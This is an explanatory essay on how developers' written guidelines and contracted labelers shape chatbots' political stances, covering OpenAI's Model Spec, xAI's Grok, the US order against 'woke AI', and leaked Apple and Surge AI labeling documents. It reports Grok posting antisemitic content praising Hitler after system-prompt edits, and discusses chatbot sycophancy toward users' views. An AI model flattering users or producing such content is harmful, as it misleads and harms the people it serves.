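OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February 2025 and emphasized what it called intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. The summary of the rules in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes "Assume an objective point of view", "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and "No topic is off limits". The revision thus put describing several positions and arguing for one on request under separate rules. Another rule prohibits helping with the targeted manipulation of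 political views.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's models did not yet fully reflect the text, and The Verge reported that the revision would not immediately change ChatGPT's behavior. OpenAI put the document in the public domain and released the prompts it used to test compliance, as announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

Each rule now has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The October 2025 version uses politics to explain why OpenAI sets default behavior. If a model had to work out in every conversation how to reconcile staying neutral with helping a user debate freely, its behavior would be less predictable. Hints from the context can change some defaults, such as tone. Others, such as objectivity, "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", as OpenAI put it in 2026, and only an explicit instruction can override them.

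This partly settles the voting-age question that the 2022 guidelines left open. The default calls for a balanced answer to "Why should 16-year-olds be allowed to vote?" because the question doesn't explicitly tell the model to leave out the other side, as "Write an argument for voting at 16" does. The same principle implies that ChatGPT shouldn't start slanting its answers if it infers from earlier conversations that a user votes Republican. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can explicitly choose a different point of view, but OpenAI has committed to never intentionally compromising objectivity through its own standing instructions in ChatGPT.

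OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the text in September, October and December 2025, with the latest, as of late August 2026, on August 18. Most of the changes concern teenagers, mental health and models that carry out tasks on their own. The August update clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for loaded political questions. The notes list no new rule specifically about politics.

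The Model Spec's intended readers have changed more than its political rules. OpenAI wrote the first draft partly for labelers. In 2026 it listed employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as the people it wants the Spec to help, and noted that the text leaves out some internal policy distinctions. The main body consists of instructions to the model. OpenAI also mentioned deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers. A model can learn a rule this way without a labeler interpreting it first, so outsiders may no longer learn much from the public text about what labelers read.

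### Measuring bias and asking the public

In October 2025, OpenAI reported its own measurement of political bias. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press article on the results, the company looked for faults such as emphasizing one perspective over others, dismissing the user's viewpoint and refusing to engage with a political question. The article objects that checking for these faults does not test whether an answer is accurate. A chatbot could avoid all of them and still misstate the cost of a tax cut.

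OpenAI also found that strongly charged liberal prompts skewed its models' answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did. The article interprets the project mainly as an attempt to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. But sycophancy alone would skew answers equally in both directions. The difference could come from a lean the models already had, or the liberal test prompts could have been more provocative.

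Outside tests raise doubts about the neutrality of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o-mini often took sides in *IssueBench*, and Americans in the Polarization Research Lab's experiment judged OpenAI's models the most slanted. GPT-5 scored lower than Gemini, Grok and Claude on the even-handedness test by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. But none of the three tests was designed to measure compliance with the Model Spec.

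*SpecEval* (2025) comes closer because it tests whether models follow their own developers' published rules, using other models as judges. OpenAI released a similar set of tests in March 2026 and reported broad improvement from older models to newer ones. It attributed a small part of that improvement to judging old models by new rules. OpenAI tried to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. That is a sensible way to find rules that a model doesn't follow at all, but it takes many matched prompts to detect a model that follows the neutrality rule slightly more often for one party than for the other.

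OpenAI has meanwhile let some members of the public comment on the rules. Before the February 2025 revision, it ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which it said did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The September 2025 update included several changes based on public input from a process OpenAI calls Collective Alignment. The pilot participants far outnumber the 40 or so labelers who worked on InstructGPT, but their influence is different because they can propose better rules on controversial topics, while OpenAI's staff approve the final text and labelers or models apply it. In Coyne's terms, the public has gained an advisory role, and the company keeps the authority.

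### Project Lily

In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on documents leaked to the technology news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, published the same month, the contractors summarize what the user wanted, then critique several versions of the reply and rate each from one to seven.

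The reported instructions are about manner, not politics. Contractors should mark down flattery, emojis, patronizing tones and "AI-speak". ChatGPT also shouldn't pose as a person. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives the example that it may write "I found some information", but not "I know what that's like". Such rules can still affect a model's political stance. A contractor who marks down flattery will tend to mark down an answer that simply agrees with the user about immigration, whichever side the user is on.

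Project Lily also shows that labelers may not check everything a rule in the Model Spec requires. Under the first draft, the chatbot was supposed to explain how much support each view has, which takes research to check. Contractors on Project Lily flag only obvious factual mistakes, so a confident, well-written answer that exaggerates the support for one side could get a high rating. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams check accuracy separately.

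One contractor complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. The complaint comes from a single anonymous worker, but if it is typical, the ratings may combine several versions of the rules, and a model trained on all of them would learn a compromise that isn't in any version. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, also reports that the leaked material doesn't identify which model the ratings are for, so outsiders can't compare these instructions with a finished chatbot.

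The Insider also reports that the company Mercor organizes the work through a recruitment firm, and that one reviewer lives in North America and earns more than $50 an hour. This reviewer's situation is very different from that of the freelancers in Bangladesh and the Philippines who answered OpenAI's 2022 survey, but we can't tell from one reviewer where the rest live.

### Contractors who let AI do the rating

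A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that some contractors had broken a more basic rule, which forbids them to use AI for the work. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three Cox interviewed about these projects said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one claimed that it happened "all the time". Mercor confirmed that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

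Other contractors check the work for signs of AI, such as repetitive wording, overused dashes and suspiciously fast completion. They are told not to rely on detection software, to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to tell suspects what gave them away. These reviewers cannot use Grammarly or AI translation either. The ban could narrow the labeler pool by favoring people who already write fluent English.

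A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, and the two-answer formula supports that doubt. If 45% of labelers prefer a balanced answer to a one-sided one, the chatbot gives the balanced answer 12% of the time at β = 0.1. That share rises only to 14% if one labeler in ten chooses at random, and to 17% if one in ten always picks the answer they think is worse.

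Labelers who secretly consult a chatbot are a bigger problem, because their errors all favor the same kind of answer. If one in ten lets a chatbot choose, and the chatbot always prefers the balanced answer, the share rises from 12% to 55%. The resulting model would look more neutral, but part of that neutrality would have come from the chatbot, along with whatever the chatbot had learned from its own labelers and training text. Someone comparing the model with the guidelines might credit all of its neutrality to the rule or the labelers who followed it.

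## xAI's instructions to its tutors, and the US federal rule against "woke AI"

OpenAI's rules describe how a neutral chatbot should behave, without naming an ideology it should avoid. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, named one when it instructed its labelers, whom it calls AI tutors, to look for "woke ideology" in the answers of its chatbot, Grok. "Woke" is a mostly critical term for progressive views on race, gender and social justice. In July 2025, President Donald Trump used the same word in an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy.

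### What xAI told its tutors

Business Insider reported in February 2025, based on xAI's internal documents, that tutors had to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* describes two more rules from the onboarding documents. Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and shouldn't claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that xAI had reviewers challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. One sample question weighed misgendering someone against a nuclear war, and one of the tutors' projects was called "political neutrality".

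The rule against false balance is sensible for a question like whether the earth is flat. But a tutor who sees no merit in voting at 16 can mark down a balanced answer about the voting age and believe that the rule requires this. Under OpenAI's idea of describing several positions, the tutor would have had no reason to mark that answer down for its balance.

Telling tutors to look for bias on only one side can also replace one lean with another. Suppose tutors compare a left-slanted answer with an equally well-written right-slanted one. Four in five tutors ignore the slant and split evenly, while the rest mark down the left-slanted answer because their instructions name left-wing bias as a fault. The right-slanted answer then wins 60% of the comparisons. As in the voting-age example, a majority of that size at β = 0.1 makes a chatbot give the favored answer more than 90% of the time, even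 if it started out leaning clearly the other way. The training wouldn't stop in the middle, because nothing in these comparisons rewards a balanced answer. xAI could avoid this by including a balanced answer in each comparison and telling tutors to prefer it, as long as they didn't reject it as false balance.

Real tutors may have followed the instructions less uniformly than this. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, labelers given only a short definition disagreed with each other as much as those who gave their personal opinions. People disagree at least as much about what is woke as about what is hate speech.

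The tutor team was far larger than the one behind InstructGPT. Futurism's *Fire in the Hole* reports about 1,500 workers and contractors, with advertised pay of $35 to $65 an hour. In September 2025, xAI deactivated the Slack accounts of at least nine senior employees who had helped run the team, according to screenshots leaked to Business Insider. xAI also cut the tutor workforce that month. Tests of more recent Grok models may therefore reflect the work of different tutors, or of tutors with different instructions.

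### Grok's answers and its system prompt

Grok's answers changed in 2025, but xAI was also repeatedly rewriting its system prompt. A new system prompt can change a chatbot's stance within minutes, without new labels.

The first political controversy over the prompt came in February, the month of Business Insider's report. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how an update briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. In May, another employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the change.

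In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it called right-wing violence in the United States deadlier than left-wing violence, and he promised a fix. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated the prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then made antisemitic posts in which it praised Hitler. xAI also newly instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Fortune (2025) cites an expert who thought the new instructions explained Grok's shift to the right. Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

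The New York Times then tested system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They gave Grok the questions and the prompts through its API, the interface for outside software. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer for lack of "neutral statistics". With the early July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

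By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* gives the same account, while The Decoder reports only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics.

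Oddly, an attempt to make Grok less progressive moved a third of its answers to the left. Perhaps the new prompts mainly made Grok more willing to take sides, and its training determined which side it took. Grok's change from refusing the question about violence to answering it would fit this explanation.

The test is good evidence that prompts can change Grok's stances. However, xAI released Grok 4 in the same week as the July 11 prompt, so the comparison isolates the effect of the prompts only if the reporters used the same model throughout.

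A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these prompts gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Leaving out the system prompt doesn't undo a model's training, so if the tutors' instructions had pushed Grok far to the right, this version should have been to the right of its competitors.

The tutors may still have had some effect. Without them, Grok might have been further left than ChatGPT instead of level with it. To find out, xAI would have to train the same model with and without the tutors' ratings, or have the same tutors rate the same answers with the passage on "woke ideology" removed from their instructions. xAI has published its system prompts but no such experiment.

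Tests from 2026 suggest that Grok's training now sets it apart from other models, though they don't show whether the tutors are the reason. In *PoliticsBench*, Grok was the only one of eight models without a clear liberal lean. If the researchers used Grok through the API without xAI's public prompt, as is usual in such studies, that prompt can't explain the result. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Grok 4.3 went along with a strongly liberal user on abortion less than Grok 3 did, but this finding is based on few usable conversations.

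Between any two versions, xAI could have changed the training text, the example answers, the AI judges and the tutors' instructions at once. Musk had publicly asked X users for training facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Snoswell notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used them. If it did, those facts could have moved Grok to the right without any tutor comparing two answers.

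### Executive Order 14319

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025, about two weeks after Grok's posts about Hitler. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. It gives three examples. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when asked for images. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other groups. A third said that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. xAI's sample question for tutors poses much the same dilemma.

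Agencies may buy only large language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: models must be truthful when users want facts or analysis, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

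The ban covers only intentional encoding, so it excludes much of the political lean that researchers have measured. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained only on facts and falsehoods leaned left, although nobody had intended this. The ban would also not cover labelers who unknowingly prefer answers close to their own politics. Labeling guidelines that favored either side would be a much clearer violation.

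Because the order makes an exception for judgments that users can see, vendors can also comply by disclosing a model's ideological judgments through its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. A company could therefore openly sell an agency a model with a conservative or progressive prompt. Labeling guidelines might count as relevant documents, but the order doesn't list them.

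The order covers only federal purchases, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor has to pay for taking the model out of service.

### What the budget office lets agencies ask

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, explained how to apply the order in a memo of December 11, 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the two principles but drops DEI as the example of a dogma. Vought, OMB's director, tells agencies to request at least four things from every vendor:

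- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model
- model, system or data cards, which typically summarize the training, the risks and the test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

None of these has to include the labeling guidelines or describe the labelers. A card that describes crowd workers in terms as general as Anthropic's would appear to satisfy the second item.

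An agency that needs more assurance can ask about activities before and after pretraining ends. Vought's examples include actions that affect how factual outputs are, system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and red teaming for bias. The agency can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts.

Vought does not mention labelers, their demographics or their instructions in the memo. An agency could argue that labeling guidelines are among the actions that affect factuality. It could also ask for them directly, because Vought's list only gives examples of relevant information. But a vendor has no standing duty to hand them over, and an official who asks only for the listed items could miss the role of labelers entirely.

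The examples come closer to covering labelers when they address work done abroad. Agencies may ask about any training or development outside the United States, including the type of activity and the country. On a natural reading, this includes comparisons made by labelers in Kenya or the Philippines. An answer would show where the work was done, but not whom the vendor hired or what instructions it gave them. Judging by the international surveys, location is the least useful of these three facts for predicting a model's politics.

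The order covers how developers make a model, but the minimum documents mostly describe the finished product. This helps agencies avoid demanding sensitive technical data, as Vought asks, and suits the many vendors who are resellers and know little about a model's training. Testing outputs also detects a slant regardless of its cause. But the order forbids intentional bias, and outputs alone rarely show intent. xAI's instructions to its tutors would be far better evidence of intent than any number of Grok's answers.

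Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny. Agencies have to add the new terms to those contracts only to the extent practicable, before they use an option to extend a contract. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

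### From principles to contract terms

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The best documented attempt is a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the clause on September 28. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text.

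| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Commercial efforts to ensure that the model follows the principles | Ensure that it follows them | Reasonable efforts to make it prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favor of dogmas such as DEI | Same ban, without naming DEI | Ban removed, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
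| Cost of removing the model | Contractor may have to pay | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the order |

The June draft came closest to covering labelers. It listed ways a slant might enter a model, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. Labelers' demonstrations and comparisons shape a model during fine-tuning, so guidelines like xAI's could have put a contractor in breach. GSA also planned unannounced tests with its own benchmarks, which it would disclose only if it took action against a contractor for bias.

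The draft drew more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections, and the "unbiased AI principles" among the disputed terms. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA then removed most references to the principles. Contractors must now use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model so that it puts accuracy and objectivity first. This requirement still covers the work of labelers but no longer singles out fine-tuning as a source of ideology.

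A contractor also has seven days to report a change that materially increases the bias of a model's outputs. New labeling guidelines could be such a change, but the agency wouldn't know about them, so it would depend on the contractor to notice their effect.

According to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, GSA cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts with a "Hallelujah". She thought the cuts reflected how unworkable the requirement is, both technically and contractually, but GSA can't drop it entirely while the executive order stands.

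The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, and GSA still plans a formal rulemaking. It is too early to know whether the clause will change any model's stance. Developers often sell the same model to agencies and the public, so a change made to keep a federal contract could also reach ordinary users.

### Correcting a slant, or adding one

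Supporters of such rules can point to an existing slant. In the Polarization Research Lab's experiment, Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models they saw leaned towards Democratic views. A government also has a better reason than most customers to insist on neutrality, because it serves citizens of every party. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection against outputs that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

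A rule against deliberate slant need not favor the government's views. Out of Control's *How to Prevent Woke AI* defines "woke AI" as a system deliberately manipulated so that its outputs, on average, favor or exclude a specific political or cultural viewpoint. Under this definition, a chatbot that its developer tuned to favor conservatives would also be woke. The definition is fairer than the ordinary meaning of the word, but it is hard to see why anyone who wanted an even-handed rule would name it after one side's ideas.

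*Is Your Chatbot Really 'Woke'?* (Becher, 2025) cites experts who warn that true neutrality may be impossible and that requiring it could damage trust in AI. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but objects to testing for "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what is ideological. An official could decide that a view is ideological and then refuse to work with a company whose model expresses it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees a similar danger even in the milder requirement to be accurate and objective, though he thinks the final clause is much less open to political abuse than the drafts.

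The two sides partly disagree about what a correction should aim for. Someone who looks only for progressive bias can find fewer and fewer examples as a model moves to the center and then past it. Vought suggests a test with paired prompts, which avoids this error because it penalizes unequal treatment in either direction.

Paired prompts can't show which claims are accurate, however. If one prompt asks for the evidence that vaccines are safe and the other for the evidence that they are dangerous, equally persuasive answers would be even-handed but misleading. Somebody has to decide when accuracy should take priority over balance. xAI's rule against false balance left that decision to its tutors. GSA has reserved the right to assess models for bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government", so a contractor may not know in advance how the government will judge its model.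 A cautious company could respond by telling its labelers to prefer vague answers or refusals on any subject that might offend the current administration.

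## Apple and Surge AI: leaked instructions on which topics are sensitive

Apple issued new guidelines to some of its labelers in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. His administration was already attacking companies, including Apple, over their diversity policies. His order on "woke AI" didn't come until July, so Apple can't have been complying with it. In September 2025, Politico compared the new guidelines with the previous ones and reported changes on diversity, vaccines, elections and Trump.

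The labelers work in Barcelona for Transperfect, a translation company that also labels data for AI developers. About 200 people there work on Apple's models, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. iThinkDifferent's *How Trump’s return is reshaping Apple AI guidelines ahead of 2026 launch* says each evaluates around thirty prompts a day, checking whether an unreleased chatbot discriminates, reveals copyrighted content or discusses controversial subjects. Politico saw two documents, one that labelers used from 2024 to early 2025 and the one from March.

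### What Apple changed

The older guidelines classed intolerance as harmful. MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* quotes them as saying that it involves "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". Apple removed that passage and a mention of systemic racism, and lengthened its list of sensitive topics.

| Subject | 2024 to early 2025 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
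| Intolerance | Harmful | Passage removed |
| Systemic racism | Mentioned | Mention removed |
| Discrimination | Harmful | Harmful |
| LGBTQ+ rights, gun control | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| Diversity policies, vaccines, elections | Not on the sensitive list | Sensitive |
| Territorial disputes | Sensitive in general | Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan added by name |
| Donald Trump | 3 mentions | 11 mentions |
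| Apple's reputation | No separate category | New category |

MobileSyrup reports that the new label for diversity policies is "controversial", while 9to5Mac reports that it is "sensitive". According to AppleInsider, a news site about Apple, the "controversial" label means that labelers should pay close attention to how the model handles the topic, and that the answer needs more consideration, context and evidence.

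### Why the list matters

A company can change its chatbot's stance without changing its neutrality rule, by changing which topics the rule covers. A labeler who thinks a view is harmful will mark down an answer that presents it sympathetically, while one who thinks the topic is controversial will mark down an answer that leaves the view out.

Suppose a user asks, "Should my company scrap its diversity program?" One answer defends the program, and another gives the main arguments on both sides and the evidence on what such programs achieve. Under the older guidelines, a labeler could decide that wanting to scrap the program shows a reluctance to embrace diversity, and mark down the balanced answer for treating a harmful view as reasonable. Under the March guidelines, the same labeler should prefer the balanced answer because the topic is now classed as controversial.

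Not every labeler would have read the older passage that way, since someone can oppose a particular program without being intolerant. Suppose the revision lowered the share of labelers who preferred the answer defending the program from 60% to 40%, without changing anyone's opinion of diversity programs. By the two-answer formula with β = 0.1, a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer would defend the program 98% of the time under the old guidelines and 2% of the time under the new ones.

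Naming a topic, as OpenAI did in its "culture war" list, also saves labelers from deciding whether it is controversial. Apple's additions of Crimea and Taiwan probably make little difference here, because disputed territories were already on the list. They mainly help labelers who don't think of Taiwan as disputed.

Vaccines are a harder case. A labeler who takes "sensitive" to mean "give both sides" could mark down a plain statement that vaccines don't cause autism. One who follows AppleInsider's description would want more evidence for that statement. Listing vaccines as sensitive could therefore make a chatbot's answers vaguer or better supported, depending on how Apple explained the term to its labelers.

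### Trump's supporters and Apple's own name

Both versions of the guidelines include the prompt "Hey, can you tell me why Trump supporters are so radical?" In the older one, Apple said the prompt was potentially "an example of discrimination based on political affiliation". In the newer one, Apple told labelers to scrutinize the word "radical", because it could seem inflammatory and because applying it to a whole group can be stereotyping.

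An answer that questions the generalization would do well under either version. 9to5Mac also reports that Apple added detail about Trump without changing how the model should behave towards him. The revision could still have an uneven effect, because the older explanation states a principle that also covers Democrats, whereas the newer one focuses on one word and one group. A labeler who remembers the example better than the reason for it might let "Why are Democrats so radical?" pass.

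Apple also made itself a sensitive topic. Particle News' *Apple disputes report of AI guideline changes tied to Trump's return* calls the new category "Apple Brand Impacts". It covers prompts about the company, its executives and its reputation. According to iThinkDifferent, labelers have to watch for mentions of Tim Cook, Craig Federighi, Eddy Cue and Steve Jobs, and rate answers partly on how well they protect the brand. AppleInsider says that asking labelers to flag content that might disparage executives is neither controversial nor unique to Apple.

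Protecting a brand is a different aim from neutrality. If a user asks whether iPhones cost too much, a labeler protecting Apple has a reason to prefer the gentler answer even if the harsher one is better supported. Apple's managers didn't tell the labelers who the client was, but Apple's name appears dozens of times in the documents. Labelers who guess what a client wants when the guidelines don't cover a case would therefore have easily guessed whose interests to consider.

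### Ordinary upkeep or a political change

Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false". It said it uses outside vendors to evaluate its models on structured topics, including sensitive ones, and updates these topics regularly. Phil Shawe, Transperfect's co-chief executive, also dismissed claims as completely false, though Politico noted that he didn't specify which ones. He said Transperfect had received more than 70 updates to its guidelines over the past year and that none had changed any policy.

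Neither statement contradicts the specific edits that Politico reported. Apple could have kept a policy of treating controversial topics carefully and changed only the list of topics. AppleInsider sees the revision in roughly this way, as an update meant to keep the topics current. It also argues that a company trying to please Trump would not have continued to support diversity and green energy.

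Other parts of the revision fit this reading. New passages cover what Apple calls "longitudinal risks", such as users becoming emotionally attached to AI and automation eliminating jobs, which have no obvious connection with Trump. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. At 70 updates a year, about a dozen would fall in any two months, so some revision was bound to follow the inauguration closely.

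Routine updating explains the additions better than the removals, because elections and Gaza were in the news, but that is no reason to delete a definition of intolerance. According to MobileSyrup, Apple was probably responding to Trump's campaign against diversity policies. Apple could also have dropped the definition because labelers found it too vague to apply, and the two documents don't show which explanation is right. The motive makes no difference to the model's stance, because labelers would apply the same text either way.

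### What the Apple documents leave open

Nobody outside Apple has compared a model trained under the 2024 guidelines with one trained under the March version, so it is not publicly known whether the change in instructions changed a chatbot's opinions. A test in which the same labelers judge the same answers under each version would at least show whether the new text changes their choices.

It's also uncertain how Apple used the ratings. Apple said that its vendors *evaluate* its models. If it used the ratings only to compare finished versions, they could still have influenced which version it kept, but Apple would not have trained the model on them directly. AppleInsider suspects that the product was a new Siri that would pass some requests to a web agent running on Google's Gemini. In that case, Google's labelers could have more influence on some of its answers than Apple's.

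The Barcelona team may be only part of the labeler pool. Luciana, in *This is Capitalism*, describes working as an annotator on Apple projects for an unnamed outsourcing company in Spain. She writes that Apple makes such companies compete with one another to get lower prices, and that her employer sets productivity targets that are impossible to meet. Thirty prompts in an eight-hour day would leave 16 minutes for each, which is enough to read an answer carefully but not to keep checking a 125-page document that changes about every five days. Labelers in a hurry may rely on an older version they remember.

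### Surge AI's safety guidelines

Apple wrote the guidelines that Transperfect's workers followed, but Surge AI, one of the largest data-labeling companies, seems to have written its leaked rules itself. Surge hires labelers through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech. Its clients include Google and OpenAI, according to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), and Futurism reports that its workers also help train Anthropic's Claude.

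In July 2025, Inc. magazine found an 83-page Surge document, "Updated Safety Guidance", that anyone with the link could open. Surge had last updated it in July 2024. It covers subjects including medical advice, sexual content, violence and hate speech, and many of its examples distinguish between requests that look similar.

| The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|
| An essay about gay people "all wanting to push the gay agenda on us" | "What's a good joke about gay people?", with a joke that isn't insulting |
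| "How do I break into an office building?" | "How do people break into office buildings?", in general terms |
| Instructions for making a 3D gun | How manufacturers make guns, and how the kinds compare |

Surge treats the essay and the joke as questions about harm to people with a protected characteristic. OpenAI had put homosexuality on its list of "culture war" topics, where the chatbot was supposed to describe viewpoints. Neither approach is unreasonable, but they can lead labelers to different answers. For example, an essay against same-sex marriage argues for a political position and doesn't have to attribute an agenda to anyone. A labeler who thinks first of controversy will probably accept a request for such an essay, but one who thinks first of protected groups may not.

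The two companies' instructions also differ on medical questions. Surge's rule was that the chatbot should never give medical advice and should send the user to a healthcare professional. If a parent asks whether to vaccinate a child, a labeler following that rule would prefer a disclaimer, while one following Apple's March guidelines would look for context and evidence.

Surge told its workers that most of the changes let chatbots "do MORE than we allowed them to do before". It added that labelers who marked something unsafe but personally thought it was fine might be misreading the rules or overthinking. This gives lenient labelers a reason to doubt strict readings of the rules, without giving strict labelers a similar reason to doubt lenient ones. Personal opinion can therefore affect the ratings despite the detailed rules, and how permissive the ratings are would depend partly on how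 many lenient people Surge hired.

Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that such work involves a "very murky, gray zone". Labelers have to guess whether a user is curious or dangerous. He also criticized a rule that labelers should mark claims of AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety" because they are not dangerous content, and he sees a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking in it. Inc. takes the rule to mean that superintelligent AI is no cause for concern. That goes too far, because a labeler can file a claim outside the safety categories without judging whether it is true.

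Surge responded that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were intentionally provocative. Parts of it may be that old, but it was last updated only a year before Inc.'s report. The advice on marking things unsafe is clearly addressed to raters, though they could have been rating for research. Inc. doesn't connect the document with any particular chatbot, so we can't look for its effects in one.

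### Rules the developer may never see

Business Insider obtained another leaked document, a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's workers could or couldn't use while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, the approved sources included Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, and the barred ones included The New York Times and Reddit. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes the purpose as helping Claude learn to give higher-quality responses.

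Such a list can affect political answers even without political instructions. OpenAI's first Model Spec gave more weight to views that reliable sources support, but left labelers to judge which sources are reliable. With its list, Surge makes part of that judgment for its labelers. A labeler checking an answer about tax cuts could rely on Bloomberg but not on The New York Times. Surge may have barred sites for legal rather than political reasons, although many of the approved sites also restrict the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic for this use.

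Anthropic said that Surge had created the spreadsheet "without our involvement" and that Anthropic had not known of it until that day. Surge declined to comment on this point. If Anthropic's account is right, a contractor set rules for training Claude that Anthropic had never read. Coyne's idea of labelers as an extension of the developer doesn't fit this case well, because the labelers were acting on Surge's behalf in the choice of sources.

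Contractors also write rules with their clients' knowledge. A customer quoted on Surge AI's website credits its team with help in "designing our tasks and guidelines". Contrary Research's *Surge AI* reports that Surge's experts have written rubrics, the scorecards for grading a model's performance. A developer could therefore publish every guideline it had written and still leave out some of what its labelers read. A federal agency that asked for labeling guidelines could miss the same material unless it also asked for the contractors' documents.

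Surge works for several competing developers. If it gave workers on different projects the same advice on hate speech or reliable sources, the developers' models could end up with similar stances without the companies having agreed on anything. No study has tested this. Researchers would need to know which contractors each developer used, then check whether models that share a contractor are more alike than models that don't.
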